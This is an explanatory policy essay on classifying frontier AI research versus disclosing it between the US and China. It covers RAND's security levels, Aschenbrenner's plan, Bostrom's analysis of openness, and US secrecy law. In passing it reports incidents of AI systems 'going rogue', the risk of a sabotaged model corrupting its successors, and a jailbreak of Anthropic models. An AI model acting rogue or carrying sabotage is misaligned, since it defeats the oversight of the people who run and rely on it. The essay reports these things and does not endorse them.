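# Secrecy or Disclosure: Classifying Frontier AI Research and Building Confidence Between Rival States

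## What frontier AI developers keep secret, and who might be told

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the research that produces them. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, and both governments see them as a source of national power. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and cites a Chinese five-year plan that aims to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. People disagree about how much outsiders should know about this work. Some want governments to classify the research so a rival cannot copy it. Others want rival governments to tell each other more so neither acts on a wrong guess. Still others think nearly all research should be public and only the finished models need guarding.

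Suppose an American company begins the largest training run to date. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its size is measured in total arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The US government can keep the run secret, which gives a rival state no warning, but the rival may assume the worst if it finds out. The government can also announce the run publicly, which might push the rival to compete harder, or tell only the rival government.

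In November 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. The passage, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), also put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Officials in Beijing and Washington could read all of this at the same time.

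Classification means that a government legally restricts information to people it has cleared and penalizes disclosure. Restricted publication is broader and covers any research withheld from open publication, whether by law or by the developer's choice. A company that keeps a training method as a trade secret is restricting publication, even though the method is not classified. Selective disclosure means revealing chosen facts to chosen parties and withholding the rest, as in the private message to the rival government.

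A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification, data exchange or a hotline, that makes a rival's conduct more transparent and lowers the risk of misjudgment. It is usually voluntary. Arms control goes further and limits what a state may build or use. Lonergan classifies the AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 as confidence-building measures because they do not restrain either side's innovation, alter the balance of power or provide any means of enforcement or verification. Verification means checking a party's claims without relying on trust in that party. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes confidence-building first and arms control later. The two countries would first notify each other of major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds,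 and would negotiate a ban on training above a strict limit, with monitoring of chip production and use, only at a later stage.

### Six kinds of information

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organization RAND (2024), focuses on them because they result from everything a developer has spent on computing, data and research. Someone who steals the weights needs little more than computing power to run the model, and can run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

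Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that from 2012 to 2023 such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and skilled engineers to apply it, but it can then improve every model they train, whereas a stolen weight file works at once but is only one model. Participants in RAND's workshop said that some of the most valuable methods could leak through an overheard phone call.

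The other four kinds are the size and timing of training runs, capabilities and evaluation results (from structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves), incidents, and safety methods. They differ widely in what a rival could do with them and in how much learning them might reassure it.

| Information | What a rival gains by learning it | What reassurance it could give |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of the model, without the cost of training | Almost none that test results could not give at less risk |
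| Algorithmic secrets | Cheaper or better training for later models, if it has the chips and engineers | Very little, since a method rarely reveals what its owner intends |
| Size and timing of training runs | A picture of the developer's pace and resources, and a date to race against | No hidden project is about to produce a surprise |
| Capabilities and evaluation results | A target to match, and evidence that an ability is within reach | The model lacks a feared ability, or the developer knows about it and has safeguards |
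| Incidents | Knowledge of weak points in a model or its security | A strange event was an accident and not an attack |
| Safety methods | Models that are easier to control and sometimes more useful | The developer can control what it builds, and the rival can adopt the same safeguards |

The rows overlap, especially for safety methods. Amodei wants these methods to spread, and describes a "race to the top" in which companies adopt safety techniques that another company has published. But a safety technique can also improve a product, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does. It trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, which makes the model both better aligned and more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it as their example of a valuable secret, because a rival that obtained it before publication could have applied it to every language model it trained from then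 on.

### Technical and strategic information

An older distinction from Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) helps to sort the six. It divides information about AI development into technical information, such as research papers, data and source code, and strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and timelines. The division draws on the philosopher Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which weighed openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. On Krakovna's reading, Bostrom thought that strategic openness was likely to be beneficial in both the short and the long term, but that technical openness does good at first and can later intensify a race.

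Weights and algorithmic secrets are clearly technical. The timing of a training run is strategic, and news of an incident is mostly strategic too. A government that followed this distinction would tell its rival what its own developers are doing and when, but not how.

A strategic disclosure can also reveal technical information. In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before the later stages of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on December 4 with Anthropic's own curve and noted that labs rarely share such data. Both companies had a strategic purpose, which was to find measures that developers could use to slow down together. Within hours, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, had identified three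 unreleased models on Anthropic's charts, from August, September and November, and reported that the newest scored well above the company's best public model. The article also explained that labs had treated these curves as among their most sensitive data because a falling curve reflects the quality of a company's data work, model design and algorithms. A competitor can see from the curve how well a company's methods work, though not how to reproduce them.

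### Four audiences

A rival government mainly wants to know that no large AI project is being hidden from it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, partly because it could assure adversaries that there were no secret computing clusters or training runs. A rival also has more to gain from technical details than any other audience, and less reason to take a developer's word. Krakovna noted early that it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of its technical information a company is really sharing.

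Allies worry more about being cut off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on frontier AI, reports that restrictions on access in June 2026 hit allies indiscriminately, and it criticizes restricting access by unexplained administrative letter. It recommends schemes that preserve priority access for allied cyber security agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, and secure channels for sharing what defenders learn about attackers, neither of which requires handing over model weights.

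Companies can tell domestic regulators in confidence what they would never publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, 2026) offers one framework for both public documents, such as the "system cards" that describe a model, and the private periodic reports that new regulation requires. The US government can also receive information through a voluntary review of "covered frontier models", which it identifies with a classified test. Developers' own commitments are more limited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the written safety commitments of twelve developers, and seven scored 25 percent or below for sharing information with governments and other outside bodies. Only three committed to ongoing public disclosure of their risk assessments.

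The public is the widest audience, and it includes the other three. Developers have begun to publish figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Public knowledge can also change what companies do. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of four leading developers signed an open letter after a wave of incidents in which AI systems went rogue. The letter asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if needed. Some in the industry saw the training pauses that followed at Anthropic and OpenAI as a direct result. But more publicity is not always better. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) holds that transparency is most valuable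 when purposeful and actionable, and acknowledges that mandatory disclosure may face First Amendment challenges.

When a developer publishes information, rival states learn it too, but telling only a domestic regulator reassures no one abroad. Much of the debate about disclosure is therefore about private channels between governments.

### Models used only inside a company

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and safeguard most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. It acknowledges that developers sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets.

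*The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary by Acharya and Delaney in AI Frontiers, explains why the problem is likely to grow. Companies sensibly spend months testing and refining every major model before release. But once a model can do useful research, its owner has a reason to delay its release for longer, since selling access would give competitors the same help. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back another model with gold-medal skill in competition mathematics. The three unreleased models on Anthropic's charts suggest that the practice has continued.

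These models are also the ones most worth stealing, because a country that copies a released model is still months behind the frontier and would need an internal one to catch up. Sabotage is also a danger, because a corrupted model that helps train its successors could pass the damage on to them. Acharya and Delaney conclude that the US government should require companies to tell it more about their most capable internal models and security plans, and that government testing should begin earlier in development. They want this information kept from foreign adversaries and rival companies.

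The difficulty is even greater for a rival government. It can open an account and test a released model, but for an internal model it must rely on what the developer chooses to reveal, what its spies can find, and guesswork.

### RAND's security levels

Proposals to guard frontier AI often express their requirements using five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which RAND defined in 2024. Each level describes the attacker a system should be able to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the scale with the budget and staff behind each kind of attack.

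| Level | Attacker the system can likely stop | Upper scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
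| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

RAND describes SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. Its SL5 benchmark calls for a completely isolated network to store the weights, eight independent layers of security, and protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret compartmented information. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve this, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* followed in 2026.

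Little is known about where companies stand on the scale. In 2025, AI Frontiers could cite only one public statement, Google's description of its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with SL2. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were divided about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state operation. This disagreement matters because plans for classification are meant to guard against rival states.

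The 2024 security levels cover only model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add five matching levels for algorithmic secrets, and note that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. Methods are found in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so guarding them means restricting people. Their benchmark for level 4 includes strict rules on international travel and a duty to report relationships. Level 5 includes staff with security clearances, a ban on remote work, and on-site living quarters.

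## The case for classifying frontier AI research

The best-known argument for putting frontier AI research under government security comes from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Fortune (2025) compared its purpose to that of the "Long Telegram", in which the American diplomat George Kennan tried to alert US elites to the Soviet threat. Aschenbrenner thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people, within three or four years. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, soon afterwards, and believed it would decide military competition between states. Much of his case for secrecy rests on that belief, so the case is weaker if AI matters less in war or arrives more gradually.

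### Aschenbrenner's plan

In "Lock Down the Labs," the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that developers must protect both model weights and algorithmic secrets, but on different schedules. A thief would gain little from the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The weights of an AGI would be worth far more, and the security to protect them would take years to build. Algorithmic secrets needed protection immediately, because researchers were already developing the techniques that AGI would use.

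Aschenbrenner wanted companies to start with the practices of secretive hedge funds. Some trading firms keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour of conversation. For any one breakthrough, he guessed, only dozens of people at a company need the key details, and the company could vet and monitor them. As Chinese espionage intensified, the government would have to step in. Researchers would need security clearances, would work in SCIFs, the sealed facilities the US government uses for classified material, and would be less free to leave. Data centers would have no connection to outside networks and would be guarded like military bases, and the National Security Agency would keep trying to break in to test their defenses. He cited a security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal AGI weights from companies that did everything possible on their own,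 and that getting the chance of theft below ten percent would take something close to a government project.

A later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, "IV. The Project," predicted such a project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. Aschenbrenner said this need not mean nationalization and compared it to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He wanted a proper chain of command because he thought no chief executive should control what would amount to a weapon of mass destruction. Private companies could develop civilian uses once the first dangerous period had passed. He presented this mainly as a forecast, although he also called it the only sane option. By December 2026 the companies had not merged, and the government's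 review of covered frontier models was still voluntary.

### A lead that rivals cannot copy

Aschenbrenner's first argument is that spending on chips and talent is wasted if a rival can take the results. He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, which compounds to a hundredfold over four years. If American labs kept their methods secret, the advantage could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. He also estimated that US export controls raised the cost of computing for Chinese labs perhaps threefold, so leaked methods could easily cancel the controls' effect.

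The calculation assumes that Chinese labs would not find the same methods themselves. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, asks which hard step the US government could stop China from reproducing. It rules out scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it plan and use tools, because a few engineers at the writer's startup built a good version in a few months.

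Aschenbrenner's historical example is from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi had new measurements suggesting that graphite could slow neutrons well enough to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Leo Szilard begged him not to publish them. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work, and the German project turned to heavy water. On Aschenbrenner's account, which draws on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, this wrong turn doomed the German effort. Withholding one measurement can evidently matter a great deal, but it mattered here because Bothe made a mistake. A correct measurement in Heidelberg would have told the Germans what Fermi had withheld.

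### Time for safety work

A secure lead can also allow time for safety work. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, including perhaps six extra months of research at the critical moment, while a lead of one or two months would leave no margin.

Bostrom explained in 2017 how a close race could lead developers to skip safety work. Some of that work may depend on the details of the finished system, so nobody can do it in advance. If it takes six months after the AI is otherwise ready, a developer with a comfortable lead can do it, but one in a close race would lose its lead to someone less careful by waiting. The more competitors there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. A large lead also matters if safety makes a system less effective. In Bostrom's example,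 a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and only a developer far in front could accept that.

This argument holds only if the leader uses the time it gains. Keeping secrets from China does not reduce competition among American companies, each of which might still rush to beat the others. This problem is one reason Aschenbrenner wanted the companies to merge.

### Dangerous capabilities and the timing of an attack

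Publication reaches everyone, including groups that could never do the research themselves. Aschenbrenner warned that theft of model weights could spread new weapons invented with superintelligence to dozens of rogue states. He pointed out that governments work hard to keep nuclear weapons from small states, even those that pose no challenge to the American arsenal. Bostrom considered a similar case, in which engineering a destructive microorganism becomes cheap while protecting against it remains very expensive. The more independent actors have the technology, the more likely one of them is to release the organism, on purpose or by accident.

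Unlike the first two arguments, this one does not depend on a race with China, but it covers less. It justifies guarding weights and particular dangerous findings, but not a method that only makes training cheaper, unless cheaper training would let many more people train a dangerous model.

The last argument concerns timing. Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of a model that can do AI research on its own, just before its owner used it to speed up progress. A country far behind could then catch up almost at once. A rival that knew when such a model would be ready could save its best spies and software exploits for that week. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, explained that stolen secrets also make sabotage easier. Bostrom noted that openness about capabilities would let a government see exactly when and where to take over a project run by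 one of its own companies. The same information would be just as useful to a foreign government planning an attack. Of the four arguments, only this one applies mainly to dates and test results, which rivals would exchange under plans for confidence-building.

### The Commission's recommendation and later proposals

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, brought the idea of a government project into official debate. According to MeriTalk, the first of the commission's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. That wording is about money and speed, and implies secrecy only through the comparison with the atomic bomb project.

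*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew that inference. It cited the Commission's recommendation as the strongest of many calls for the government to help secure frontier research, and asserted that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. But it also warned, after a year of research into how such a project might work, that one would be hard to set up and secure.

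The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has shifted its emphasis toward AI. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) describes the Commission's main technology proposal that year as a sweeping initiative on quantum computing, with AI alongside it. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI "from Wafer to Weights". AI, chips and data security lead the report's 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

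Other recent proposals are narrower than Aschenbrenner's. The think tank IFP recommends that the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and the government's AI testing center agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test those guidelines in a government facility. This proposal would not require moving the research.

Congress has concentrated on the copying of American technology. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) describes a June 2026 House hearing at which some witnesses testified that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing and others cautioned against broad anti-China measures. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The usual technique is distillation, in which a developer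 trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Classifying the research behind a model would not prevent distillation as long as customers can still buy the model's answers. The report recommends penalizing illicit extraction, sharing threat information and building a competitive American open-weight model.

### Bostrom on the kinds of openness

Bostrom's paper is still the fullest theoretical treatment of the question. He considered what would be good for the world rather than for any one country. He thought almost any kind of openness was desirable in the near term because it lets more people use existing techniques at little cost. He was less sure about a general rule requiring companies to be open, since they might invest less in research that competitors could copy for free. He thought the longer-term effects of openness would depend on what is disclosed.

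| Subject of openness | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Techniques spread, and a small group is less likely to monopolize AI | Competitors draw level, so the leader cannot afford to pause | Good at first, probably harmful close to superintelligence |
| Safety methods and risks | Outsiders contribute, with fewer of the developer's biases | Details may give away other secrets | Good, if it does not spill over |
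| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | The race may speed up | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Competitors have more reason to trust the project | Few, in his analysis | Generally welcome |

Bostrom's analysis strongly supports secrecy about methods but offers very little support for secrecy about goals. He also considered a compromise in which a project publishes freely while superintelligence is distant and closes later. This would bring the early benefits of openness and avoid its later dangers, but nobody could take the project's openness as a binding promise to share the gains from advanced AI. People who care most about those alive today have more reason to favor openness than people who give equal weight to future generations, because openness could bring the benefits sooner.

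The analysis fits the American case awkwardly for two reasons. First, a lead helps safety only if the careful developer holds it, and a Chinese official could make the same argument for Chinese secrecy. Second, Bostrom observed that computing power and data would determine who was ahead if everyone had the same algorithms. A country with far more chips than its rival would therefore keep much of its lead even if it published its methods.

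### What developers already withhold

When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Chatham House cites the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as one innovation that Google engineers shared in those years. According to Aschenbrenner, the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances by June 2024. They still announce results for unreleased models, as OpenAI did with its mathematics model in 2025 and Anthropic with its loss curves in December 2026.

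Companies set these limits themselves and can drop them whenever publishing suits them. The limits are also much weaker than classification. A researcher who changes jobs takes the methods along, and may face a lawsuit but not the penalties for revealing state secrets. Aschenbrenner had heard that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

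### China's limits on researchers and its open weights

China has begun to restrict the researchers themselves. Reports in May 2026 said authorities were limiting foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a reposted Globe and Mail story, attributed the limits to fears that Western companies were poaching talent. In September China extended the controls to families. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need official approval before going abroad. China had long applied such controls to nuclear scientists, university researchers and employees of state firms. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), the stated aim is to stop key technology and sensitive information from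 leaving the country.

General rules that took effect on September 15 also allow the state to bar people from leaving if they endanger "industrial or technological security". The political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define the offenses vaguely, and that outsiders will learn how the rules apply only from actual cases. The reported measures govern movement more than publication. A researcher barred from attending a foreign conference can still post a paper, but one who needs permission for a family holiday has good reason to be careful about what the paper says.

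Chinese companies give away many of their finished models. *Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that most Chinese labs publish their code and weights, and that developers have built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. The House Homeland Security Committee regards open release as a state-backed strategy to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, and finds that China has begun to make money from it.

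The two policies are compatible because a country can release the weights of an existing model to win users while keeping the people who know how to build the next one at home. China also has less to lose by giving its models away while it is behind, which may change as it catches up. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects the strongest Chinese models to stop being freely downloadable. Both countries would then be guarding their best models, and each would know less about the other.

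### Compartments slow research

Classified projects divide work into compartments so that each person knows only what the job requires. Researchers then repeat one another's mistakes and wait for permission to run code. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that security strong enough to stop a state would slow all research "a lot", including safety research. This weakens the claim that secrecy gives safety researchers more time.

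Aschenbrenner replied that America would do better to keep all the benefit of research at 90 percent speed than to lose everything it discovers at full speed. A company that accepts the delay alone loses customers, so he thought all of them should accept it together. He also expected the government to crack down eventually, and thought this would hurt much less if companies had already tightened security gradually.

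The strength of this reply depends on how much security slows research. Suppose the United States has a 12-month lead, the upper end of Anthropic's estimate, and its rival steals nothing but advances at the pace American labs kept before the security measures. The lead would last ten years if security slowed American progress by 10 percent, but only two if it slowed progress by half. Aschenbrenner's figure was an illustration, not a measurement, and it probably fits hedge-fund-style precautions better than the sealed facilities he wanted later.

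### Talented people leave

Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations. Bostrom thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. A lab that forbids publishing may therefore lose the people it most needs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Calibrating Openness in AI* argues that well-calibrated openness builds talent. Requiring security clearances would further shrink the pool of researchers, since the US government normally grants them only to citizens.

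Leading labs have already stopped publishing their main advances and still employ the researchers who produce nearly all frontier progress, which is the best reply to the objection that secrecy would drive researchers away. High pay, large computing budgets and the chance to work on the best models evidently make up for publishing less. They may not make up for constant monitoring or restrictions on changing jobs, both of which are part of Aschenbrenner's plan. China controls who may leave, but that would be much harder to impose on American staff, who can resign.

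### Fewer people can find safety flaws

Secrecy also keeps out people who might notice that a system is dangerous. Bostrom first considered this harm to safety offset, because secrecy also keeps outsiders from making the system more powerful. He then gave two reasons to think secrecy hinders safety more than capability. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, because they get frequent objective feedback on performance. Outsiders may also be more willing than a company that profits from capability to work on safety, which benefits everyone.

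He proposed disclosing risks, sharing safety techniques, and letting outside researchers help wherever they can do so without learning too much. Krakovna suggested publishing the code that defines an AI's objective, but not the code that makes it good at achieving that objective, so that the public could check what a system is for. Current language models are harder to divide this way because their behavior comes from training on huge amounts of text and feedback. It would be more practical to have government testers with security clearances examine an unreleased model without publishing anything about it, though there would be far fewer of them than researchers who can study an open model.

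Classification can also protect companies from embarrassment. Toner (2026) warned in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that concerns about intellectual property must not become an excuse to withhold information that could help governments and the public understand risks. A law that classified methods but required companies to report dangerous behavior would meet that concern, as long as officials did not classify the reports too.

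### Visible secrecy alarms the rival

A government cannot hide a project on the scale Aschenbrenner imagined. Hundreds of well-known researchers would vanish from public life, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would need land, power plants and chips. Bostrom noted that an attempt to keep something secret sometimes only draws attention to it. Chinese officials would know the project existed without knowing how close it was to success.

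Aschenbrenner replied that China would understand the importance of AGI within a few years whatever America did. He thought the danger lay in a close race, so a secure American lead would be safer than openness and would also give Washington the strength to stop other countries from building superintelligent weapons. But he was also reassured by his belief that Beijing did not yet take AGI seriously and had not begun its most extreme espionage. Five months after his essays appeared, the Commission publicly called for a program to race to AGI, which gave Beijing a reason to start.

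## What US law lets the government classify, and what it withheld in 2026

US officials can classify what the government makes, pays for or controls, and a few statutes give them broader power in particular fields. No statute lets them classify a training method that a company developed with its own money. Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that the government could classify a company's research, which is much more power than current law gives officials. In 2026 the administration mainly withheld the tests it uses to judge frontier models and its rules for reviewing them.

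### Classification by executive order

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the ordinary rules. An authorized official may classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The information must also fall under a listed subject, such as weapons systems, intelligence activities or scientific matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. The expected damage determines the level, from Confidential through Secret to Top Secret.

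Much frontier AI research would meet the subject test, but a method that OpenAI or Anthropic develops alone fails the ownership test, however dangerous it is. The government can get around this by contract, because a company that accepts classified work agrees to protect the results. The merged project that Aschenbrenner predicted would probably have relied on such contracts.

The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. No such rule applies to a company that withholds the same facts as trade secrets, and Toner worried about companies abusing trade secrecy in this way.

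### Nuclear data and patents

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, restricts certain information regardless of who owns it. This information, called Restricted Data, covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material inside them, and the use of that material to generate energy. It is secret from its creation, or "born secret", without an official having to mark it, and stays secret until the government declassifies it. The government reads the law as applying even to a private citizen who works out a weapon design from library books.

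Restricted Data covers only nuclear subjects. An AI model could produce it by working out a nuclear weapon design for a user, but Congress would need to pass a new statute to make AI methods secret from their creation. Defining which methods to cover would be hard because, unlike a bomb design, which has few other uses, a method that makes training cheaper can improve a customer-service chatbot as well as a cyberweapon.

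The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers privately funded work. The patent office shows defense agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to patent office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists.

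This law applies only when someone files a patent application. AI developers can keep their best methods as trade secrets instead, in which case the patent office never sees them.

### Export controls and published work

Export controls are the most flexible of these tools. The Commerce Department can require a license to send listed technology abroad. Showing the technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the regulations exempt unclassified technology and software that anyone can freely obtain, and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish.

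Under the exemption, a company may post a new method online for anyone to read, including people in China. If the Commerce Department put that kind of method on its control list, the company would still need a license to explain an unpublished one to its own Chinese engineers. The Biden administration kept the exemption in its January 2025 rule controlling the weights of the most capable models. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless their weights were public. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply.

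In September 1985, after years of argument over Soviet access to American laboratories, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which made it national policy to leave fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify it rather than impose a vaguer restriction. Later administrations kept the policy.

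NSDD-189 gives frontier developers little protection. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and contrasts it with proprietary research and industrial development. The leading labs' main advances stopped fitting that definition when the labs stopped publishing them, though the work of a university group that publishes everything still clearly fits.

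On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department invoked a rarely used export-control authority to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a U.S. Senate letter of August 3, 2026. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone. The department gave no public reason at first. Officials later described the problem as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They restored access for some trusted partners on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

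The exemption for published work did not apply to Anthropic's models, because the company sells access to them without releasing the weights. The directive kept people from using the models but did not make any research secret.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The government has invoked the idea of "born secret" information in court against a publisher only once. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public sources, factory visits and interviews. The government argued that the design was Restricted Data regardless of his sources, and asked a federal court to stop publication.

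In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that March. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let anyone build one at home. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to nuclear war.

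The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by computer programmer Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. No higher court has decided whether the government may treat a private person's ideas as born secret.

The injunction delayed the article by about eight months, but the information came out anyway because Hansen had worked out much of it himself and the order did not bind his newspaper. A court order against one AI company would have the same weakness if researchers elsewhere were close to the same method. The government would also have a harder case, because Warren could point to a specific catastrophe and a statute that named the subject, and neither exists for a method of cheaper training. Model weights may be easier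 to restrict than a written description of an algorithm, since a file of numbers looks less like speech, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

### Cryptographers and the NSA

The dispute over academic cryptography is closer to the AI case, because the research was private, mathematical and commercially useful. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had a near monopoly on cryptography research in the United States. Then researchers at Stanford and MIT published methods that let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

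In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' professional society that an upcoming conference might break export law. Stanford's Martin Hellman spoke anyway, and presented his students' papers himself to shield the students from legal risk. The next year the patent office placed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and a voice scrambler by inventors in Seattle. It lifted both orders within months after public protests. That same year, Justice Department lawyers advised that using export rules to stop private researchers from sharing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional.

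The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement. A study group of the American Council on Education proposed in 1981 that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, the agency seldom objected, and public research on cryptography kept growing. By 2000 the government had also relaxed most export controls on commercial encryption.

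Voluntary review gave the NSA early warning of new work but did not preserve the agency's monopoly. Researchers gave up little by cooperating, because the NSA asked for little and could not punish a refusal. The review of AI models that President Trump ordered in 2026 is also voluntary, but the companies taking part could lose more.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order is mostly about defending government and private computers against attack. Section 3, which deals with frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified set of tests and a voluntary review.

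The tests measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and a threshold for those capabilities determines which models count as covered frontier models. The NSA director decides which models meet it after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other Defense Department officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

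The voluntary review has three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
- If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
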